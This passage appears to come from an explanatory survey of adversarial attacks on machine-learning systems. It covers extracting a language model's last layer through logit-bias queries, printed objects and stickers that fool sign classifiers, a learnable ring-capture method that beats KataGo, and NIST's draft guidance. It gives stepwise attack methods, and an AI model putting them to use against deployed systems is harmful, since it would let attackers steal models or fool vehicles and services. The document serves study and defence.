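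The largest classifier in these experiments has about 1.25 million parameters, and its attackers recovered only the signs. AlexNet, from 2012, is 48 times as large, and today's language models have billions of parameters. The two large CIFAR-10 targets are also only about 52% accurate because they have no convolutional layers, while an ordinary modern network gets about 95%.

Input formats, as well as network size, limit these attacks. Most of them need inputs with many decimal places, but a service that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 brightness levels per colour value. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, so an attacker can't use such changes to measure a gradient. Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed both text and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, as open problems.

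### The last layer of a language model

Part of a large language model is easier to recover, because its last layer is linear. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last layer multiplies a list of hidden values h by a matrix W to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden width, the number of hidden values. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and two hidden values, and its logits are h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. The third logit is the sum of the other two for every prompt, so every output lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker who collects enough outputs can find that plane without knowing W or h.

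Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They sent many different prompts and made the resulting lists of logits the columns of a matrix Q. Each column is W times some list of hidden values, so the number of independent directions among the columns can't exceed the hidden width, and with enough prompts it equals the width. Rounding adds a little noise, so the attacker computes the singular values of Q, which measure how far the columns spread in each direction. The singular values drop sharply once only noise is left, and the number of large ones is the width.

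The same calculation also gives the last layer, but only up to an unknown transformation. For any invertible matrix G,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

so the outputs are the same whether the last layer is W or WG. The attacker recovers WG without knowing G.

The services returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but they also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of any token. An attacker could use a large bias to push a chosen token into the returned list, then subtract the bias from the result. Repeating this for each token gave the full list of logits.

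Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Ada has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its last layer has around 51 million weights, about 40 times as many as the largest classifier above has in total. They also found the hidden width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

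OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. The paper discusses several possible defences. A provider could remove the logit bias, although some customers use it to control what the model writes, or it could replace the bias with a list of forbidden tokens. It could also add random values to the hidden list, which would make the model look wider than it is. Splitting the last layer in two, with a nonlinear step between the halves, would remove the linear structure but require much more computation.

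### What an attacker gains

An equivalent copy turns a black-box target into a white-box one. The attacker can run backpropagation on the copy without sending more queries, and the resulting adversarial examples also work on the original, except in borderline cases that depend on rounding. Examples computed on a substitute model may not transfer. If the network is small enough, the attacker can also run a verifier on the copy to find the smallest perturbation that works.

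Whether recovering the weights is worth the effort depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to alter. Recovering the MNIST network with 100,480 parameters took about 3 million queries. Without the weights, estimating one gradient by changing a pixel at a time takes 784 queries, so a 40-step attack on one digit takes about 31,000. Recovery therefore takes fewer queries overall after about 95 digits. NIST describes more efficient black-box attacks that typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per input, and compared with those, recovery takes fewer queries only after about 3,000 inputs. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier a few times has little reason to recover its weights, but it might be worthwhile for a spammer who has to get past the same filter every day.

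Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov also point to privacy risks. Attackers with a model's weights have reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition system's training data and extracted sensitive text that a language model had memorised. Weight recovery also undermines secure inference, which uses encryption to let a customer query a model without either side seeing the other's data. Encryption hides the weights during the calculation, but the customer still receives the answers, which can be enough to reconstruct a small ReLU network.

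The attack on the language models Ada and Babbage recovered only their last layer. That layer is much less useful for computing adversarial inputs than the full weights, because the input gradient depends on every layer between the prompt and the output.

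## Printed objects and road signs that fool a classifier

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute a perturbation, but may be unable to set the pixel values the model receives. Someone who wants to fool a car's classifier, for example, may only be able to change what is in front of the camera. Printing the perturbation alters its colours, the camera adds noise, and the distance, angle and light vary from one frame to the next.

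In the first test of this kind, in 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed pictures altered with the fast gradient sign method, photographed them with a phone, and found that the photographs could still fool a classifier. But Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that printed markers let the software straighten and crop each photograph, so the classifier always received an almost frontal view of the picture.

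### Prints that fail at other distances

Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles. They computed perturbations against YOLO, a detector that finds and labels the objects in a picture. They printed 100 stop signs in four versions on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances, roughly equivalent to a few metres for a full-sized sign. The table gives the share of signs that YOLO detected.

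| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The two stronger attacks roughly halved detection at half a metre but had no clear effect at 1.5 metres, where the camera could no longer resolve the fine pattern. Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO mislabelled an altered sign in only two frames, both times as a sports ball. They argued that a car could still stop by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

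YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the experiment could hardly have detected a moderate effect there. Greater distance also did not always help YOLO detect altered signs. For signs with a coarser pattern, computed with the fast gradient sign method against a separate sign classifier, the detection rate fell from 47% at half a metre to 7% at 1.5 metres. More importantly, each attack had used a single digital picture, and its objective did not favour patterns that would survive a change of view. Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could build an example that worked under most viewing conditions.

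### Averaging over viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues put the camera into the attacker's objective, a method they called expectation over transformation. Let t be a transformation that turns the attacker's design x′ into the picture the classifier receives, such as a rotation combined with a change of lighting. If p<sub>l</sub> is the probability of the target class l, the attack solves

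maximise over x′: average over t of [ log p<sub>l</sub>(t(x′)) − λ‖t(x′) − t(x)‖₂ ]

The second term keeps the altered object looking like the original x, and λ sets its weight. The term measures distance in a colour space where pairs of colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people.

For a solid object, x′ is the texture, the colour pattern on its surface. One optimisation step works as follows:

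1. Draw 40 random views, which differ in the object's rotation and position, the camera distance and the background. For an object that will be printed, also vary the lighting, the printer's colour errors and the camera noise. To save time, up to 32 views can come from the previous step.
2. Render the object in each view. For a fixed view, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the whole rendering is Mx′ + b.
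3. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient for each rendering, and multiply it by the transpose of M to get the gradient for the texture.
4. Average the 40 gradients, move the texture a small step in that direction, and return any invalid colour to the allowed range.

A texture with two pixels shows why averaging helps. Suppose that, up close, brightening the first pixel raises the target's log-probability at a rate of 3, while brightening the second lowers it at a rate of 1. From further away, a single camera pixel records the average of the two, and brightening that pixel raises the log-probability at a rate of 4. An attack computed only for the near view brightens the first pixel by ε and darkens the second by ε. This raises the log-probability by 4ε up close but has no effect from further away, where the two changes cancel.

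The texture gradients for the two views are (3, −1) and (2, 2), and their average is (2.5, 0.5). Both entries are positive, so the attacker brightens both pixels, which gains 2ε up close and 4ε from further away. Attacks on obfuscated gradients used the same averaging to defeat defences that transform the picture at random.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with computed textures and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. They classified the photographs with Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet whose weights they had. It had correctly identified unaltered prints of both objects every time.

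| Object | Target class | Chosen target | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. Two objects are a small sample, but a simulation with ten shapes and 20 targets for each gave a similar average success rate of 83.4%. The rate varied widely between objects.

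The experiment is stronger evidence against the objection about angle than the one about distance, because the optimisation allowed any rotation but the largest camera distance was only 1.2 times the smallest. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, and that the method is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range.

### Stickers on a stop sign

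Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested a much wider range of distances. They wanted stickers that looked like graffiti and made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Their objective also averages over views, but the views include real photographs of signs:

minimise over δ: λ‖mδ‖ + N(δ) + average over i of loss(θ, x<sub>i</sub> + T<sub>i</sub>(mδ), l)

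Here m is a mask that limits the changes to the area of the stickers, and N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. T<sub>i</sub> places the stickers on the sign as it appears in picture x<sub>i</sub>. To choose the area, the researchers first ran the attack over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, and saw where the changes were concentrated.

The researchers trained two sign classifiers, one on mostly American signs and the other on mostly German ones. In the laboratory, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by test, they filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, starting about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame.

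| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers shaped like words | American signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

An attack succeeded if the classifier labeled the stop sign as the speed limit the attackers had chosen. The margin was sometimes small, as when the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31 from one position. But the stickers worked in most frames over an eightfold range of laboratory distances, so a majority vote across frames would still produce the wrong label.

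Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With rougher, partly random crops, the abstract stickers made the first classifier give the attacker's chosen answer in 70% of pictures and a wrong answer of any kind in 90%. For the second classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%.

### From a cropped sign to a whole scene

A car must detect a sign before it can classify it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the stop-sign team's pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping a sign neatly before classifying it removes most of the effects of distance and angle, whereas a detector draws its box inaccurately, so the pattern reaches its classifier in many different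 positions. They claimed that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, but not that detectors were immune.

Within two months, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) had themselves fooled both detectors, including with physical objects, although the attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* needed large perturbations. Eykholt and colleagues also report that an improved version of their method fooled YOLO. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of attacks on vehicle vision, Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe another attack that used expectation over transformation to make Faster R-CNN consistently mistake stop signs for other objects. Changes of viewpoint ruin attacks computed for a single picture, but an attacker can often overcome them by including them in the calculation.

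### Tests on commercial cars

The detectors in these experiments were public models, which attackers could study in full. Carmakers keep theirs secret, so an attack computed on a public model has to work on the carmaker's model too. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against a commercial system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models from leading brands, driving them at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park.

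Researchers reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each on two public detectors. Two of the cars they tested recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tested each combination three times. Only two worked, a rate of 6.7%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, and one used the method of Eykholt and colleagues.

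Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars store a sign in memory once they detect it. They showed a car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, and the car still reacted as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work every time the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A sticker that hides the sign 85% of the time will hide it all ten times with probability 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 20%. A fake sign that the car recognises only 15% of the time will be recognised at least once with probability 1 − 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 80%. Real frames are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. When Wang and colleagues allowed for this memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to at most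 6.6%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

Memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed on the road, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled had it. Poor transfer probably explains much of the failure.

These tests covered a complete sign-recognition feature, but they measured what the car displayed to its driver, not whether it braked. Gupta and Passerone call for benchmarks that also report collisions, emergency braking and lane departures. They consider the sensors' inputs the most exposed part of a vehicle's vision system, because an attacker needs only cheap materials and no access to the software. In one experiment they describe, sunlight reflected from a round mirror onto a 30 km/h sign made a classifier read it as 80 km/h. In another, patches on a sign worked only when headlights lit them at night.

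A car can check its camera against other sensors, but makers differ in how many they use. Tesla's cars rely on 8 to 11 exterior cameras, and Gupta and Passerone list no lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers) on them. Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. However, an attacker may be able to deceive two kinds of sensor consistently. The review cites an attack that spoofs lidar readings so that they agree with the camera's picture. The attack's designers tested it on five models that combine camera and lidar data.

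### A network that judges CT scans

In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a single network that predicts where a person would locate a faint object in a CT scan and how confidently they would detect it, on a four-point scale. The network is meant to help hospitals choose scanner settings that keep the radiation dose low. The 30,000 scans showed a plastic test block with small cylinders inside it, not patients.

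The fast gradient sign method changed the confidence score in up to 75% of cases with perturbations too small to see. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded in 52% of cases against the score and 55% against the location. Adversarial training on attacks against the score reduced the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack to 7%. When the training also covered attacks on the location, the rate was 13%. The training did not measurably change the network's ordinary performance.

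These last figures may be too optimistic. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so it should almost always succeed on an unprotected network, as it did for Carlini and Wagner. Here it succeeded less often than a single gradient step, which is a warning sign that the attack was using a poor gradient. Balli and colleagues converted the network's single confidence value into four class scores for the attack, and this conversion may have weakened the attack. Even after the network was trained on attacks against the score, the fast gradient sign method still succeeded about 60% of the time at a budget of 0.1, though almost never at budgets below 0.01.

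The attacker in this study knew the network's weights and changed the digital scan directly, so the perturbation did not have to remain effective after passing through a scanner. The study did not test whether an attack would change the dose a patient receives. A hospital would compare the network's performance over many scans at each dose, so an attacker might have to alter a large number of them.

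### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that watch a network for intruders. Outsiders cannot see such a system's weights and usually cannot query it, but they can make simple changes to their traffic without knowing anything about the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world cases and notes that academics staged some of them without malicious intent.

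An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can simply remove it, but a sticker that fools the classifier leaves the sign readable to people, who may not notice anything wrong. A sticker that works on one car may also work on every other car with the same software.

Attackers can exploit the same errors without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could use a random search instead.

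A model that fails to recognise a stop sign with stickers on it has failed on a sign that any driver could read, even if nobody ever puts such stickers on a real road. A company can reasonably decide that such an attack is unlikely, but it cannot infer from this that the model recognises every legible stop sign.

A high attack success rate is also a poor estimate of how often a model will fail by accident, because random changes are far less harmful than computed ones of the same size. Accidental failures therefore need their own tests. In an informal demonstration by Gupta and Passerone, Inception-v3 labelled a picture of a car "geyser" in simulated snow and "trailer truck" in fog.

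## Beyond images: a superhuman Go program and language models

The attacks on classifiers changed pixels, stickers or keywords. An attacker playing a board game against a program can only make legal moves, but those moves help determine the positions that the program's network judges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used this influence to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

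In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. From a position, its network computes a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search then explores sequences of moves, starting from the current position. When it is KataGo's turn in such a sequence, the search follows the move with the highest value of

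V + α p √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average estimate over the positions explored after the move, p is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and α is a constant. The second term favors moves that the search has tried less often. Each position added to the search counts as a visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without any search, and that with more than about 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

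The search still depends on the network's estimates. Suppose that α is 1, the network's favourite move has an average value of 0.99, and the only move that avoids disaster has a probability of 0.0001 and a first estimate of 0.90. The search won't try the saving move until 0.0001√N exceeds the gap of 0.09, which takes about 800,000 visits. It may find the danger sooner by following the favourite move ahead, but only if the disaster isn't too many moves away.

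### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's weights θ fixed and searched for the weights φ of another network:

maximise over φ: probability that the opponent with weights φ beats KataGo with weights θ

This resembles an attack on a classifier, but there is no input gradient to follow, because a game is a long series of separate choices. They therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts its weights to favour moves that lead to wins. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The training worked as follows:

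1. Give the opponent random weights and let it play an early, weak version of KataGo.
2. Choose the opponent's moves with a search of 600 visits. Whenever it is KataGo's turn in the search, draw the reply from KataGo's own network.
3. Train the opponent only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once the opponent wins often enough, switch to a stronger version of KataGo. After the strongest version, keep increasing the number of visits KataGo gets.

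The opponent's network was small. Evaluating one position took about a forty-eighth of the computation that KataGo's network needed.

The first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass in turn. Under the computer rules in these matches, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the other player's stones. The opponent secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where they had little chance of surviving. When KataGo passed, the opponent passed too, and KataGo got no points for the areas with stray stones in them. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, but it lost by an average of 86.

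Human players would agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, so this looks like a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had switched off its features for human-style scoring. The trick stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move. When the researchers added a rule that kept KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, the first opponent lost all 1,000 test games.

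### A ring of stones

The researchers repeated the training against KataGo with the new rule, and the second opponent found a different weakness. This opponent gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring around a few of the opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the group with a few well-timed moves, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, its network typically estimates a better than 99% chance of winning, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

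| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move can take over an hour on a powerful home computer. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%, and an appendix to the paper gives 76.7%. The downward trend suggests that search helps. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions where KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had made its decisive mistake against an earlier version of the opponent. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

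Further training partly made up for this. The opponent's final version set traps that took longer to close. In games that KataGo lost with 10 million visits, its last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games with less search. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and had it search each one with 1 billion visits, but it still chose a losing move every time.

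Training the second opponent took 2,223 GPU-days on the V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, or about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of that total, won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. The attack on passing had taken only 20 GPU-days.

The program that beat KataGo was itself poor at Go. A Go novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In a month of online play against the public, it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about beginner level. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents was therefore little indication of how badly it could play. Training by self-play had not removed such weaknesses, even though each player keeps looking for ways to beat the other. In idealised versions, self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training had not reached one.

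### A method that people can learn

Wang and colleagues tested the opponent against two other strong programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The opponent was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing.

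A person can adjust to a different program. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the opponent's games and then used the method without a computer's help:

1. Place a small group where KataGo will surround it, which creates the ring.
2. Surround the ring loosely, while holding enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring will decide the game.
3. Make the capture certain before KataGo's search detects the danger.

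He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on a public Go server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they were using 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt. The weakness is therefore a general misjudgement of ring-shaped groups and doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves.

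Other trained opponents have beaten programs of this type. Wang and colleagues cite work by Timbers and colleagues, whose opponent won 65% of games against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move. The copy had never played a human, so it is unclear whether it was superhuman.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original opponent lost all 50 games against an updated KataGo that used just 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, again by capturing rings.

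Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this up by testing three defences. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the attacker has few legal moves to choose from and even novices can learn to defend against the ring attack. A stronger player should also be harder to exploit, so making a Go program robust need not make it play worse, whereas in image classification robustness can reduce accuracy.

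A game has no equivalent of ε, because the attacker may play any legal move. Tseng and colleagues instead asked whether an attack could make the program blunder where a person would not, how much computation it took to train the attacker, and whether the program could stop the attack by searching more.

The first defence was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which by then made up a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games. In the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. This is close to the adversarial training of classifiers, except that 82% of the games used to train KataGo were still ordinary self-play.

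The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch by self-play. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that KataGo's might learn to judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails on larger groups. A vision transformer divides its input into patches and can relate distant patches directly. The transformer won two of three games against professionals. On their project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, Tseng and colleagues rate it just below superhuman at 32,768 visits.

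| Program under attack | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
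| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 65% and 56% come from different attackers and different versions of KataGo, so they don't measure how the win rate falls with more search. Between the two tests, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the first of these ring attacks to KataGo's training. The 56% therefore shows that another variant of the ring attack could beat KataGo even after it had trained on earlier ones.

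In the gift attack, the attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo, but the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

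The nine rounds protected KataGo only partially. After each round, KataGo beat the attacker it had just trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but new variants of the ring attack still worked. Some differed only in the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which made little difference to human players. The separately trained attacker reached its 81% with less than 5% of KataGo's training computation, but further training gained it almost nothing when KataGo had 4,096 visits. The original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at the same number of visits.

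Convolution can't be the only cause, because the vision transformer is also vulnerable. Even the original opponent, trained against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, Wu confirms that the attack on the transformer still targets a ring-shaped group. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. But the transformer had much less training than KataGo, and they acknowledge that a deeper transformer might not have the weakness.

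They found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. They therefore suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, so that a program can train against many more of them. Other proposals are to train with a varied population of opponents, or to keep updating the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

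### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still improving. By July 2026, its training site listed about 95 million training games and a large new network added in April. The site rates networks mostly by their results against other KataGo networks, which would not reveal a blind spot they all share. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not hold against the 2026 networks.

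That July, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin started with two extra stones and had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The report describes a quiet contest for territory, not an attack on a ring. Many observers had expected Shin to lose even with this handicap. Pelrine, who is not a top professional, had beaten a version of KataGo after giving it nine stones, which shows that knowing a specific weakness can matter much more than general skill.

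### Why language models are harder to test

Text, like a game of Go, consists of separate choices, so an attacker cannot change a token slightly in the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and backpropagation can compute a gradient for those numbers, but a small step along that gradient usually leads to a list that matches no token. Nobody can try every possible text either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>94</sup>, texts of 20 tokens. Automated search has nevertheless found texts that make trained models depart from their intended behaviour.

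Text also has no good counterpart to a small perturbation in an image, because the number of changed tokens doesn't determine whether the model should still give the same answer. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if it changes every word.

Success is clearly defined in Go, where the rules determine who won, and in classification, where an answer is wrong if it differs from the label. In a 2025 position paper, Rando and colleagues argued that attacks on language models lack such a definition, which makes attacks and defences harder to evaluate. Suppose an attack produces 100 answers to requests that a model should refuse. One judge might count 60 as failures by the model, while another excludes vague or factually wrong answers and counts only 30. The measured success rate would then differ by a factor of two for the same attack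 on the same model.

This affects proofs as well. The certificates for classifiers showed that the correct class's logit stays larger than every other logit. A verifier for a language model would need an equally exact formula for an acceptable answer, and nobody has one for most open-ended requests. Researchers can still measure narrower events exactly, such as whether a program sent a particular file to an outsider.

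### NIST's 2026 draft

On November 9, 2026, NIST published a new draft of its guidance on such attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for "super intelligence". Agentic systems can take actions, such as running programs, as well as produce text. The draft is open for comment until December 18.

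This classification doesn't depend on pixels or norms, so it also fits the Go attacks. In Wang and colleagues' attack, the goal was to win using only legal moves, and the attacker could query the network but not read its weights. Someone comparing two defences needs all of these details, because a win rate against an attacker with unlimited queries may not apply to one that can play only a few games.

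The draft covers ways of "mitigating and managing the consequences of those attacks", a more modest aim than preventing them. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, its 2025 predecessor paired each category of attack with possible countermeasures and an assessment of their limits. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that applies the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST argued that the proof supports a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update their systems.

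KataGo's history is a small test of that approach. Wu added new attack positions to its training as people found them, which stopped the known attacks and made new ones harder to find. But an attacker who trained again could still beat the May 2024 version, the last one that Tseng and colleagues attacked.
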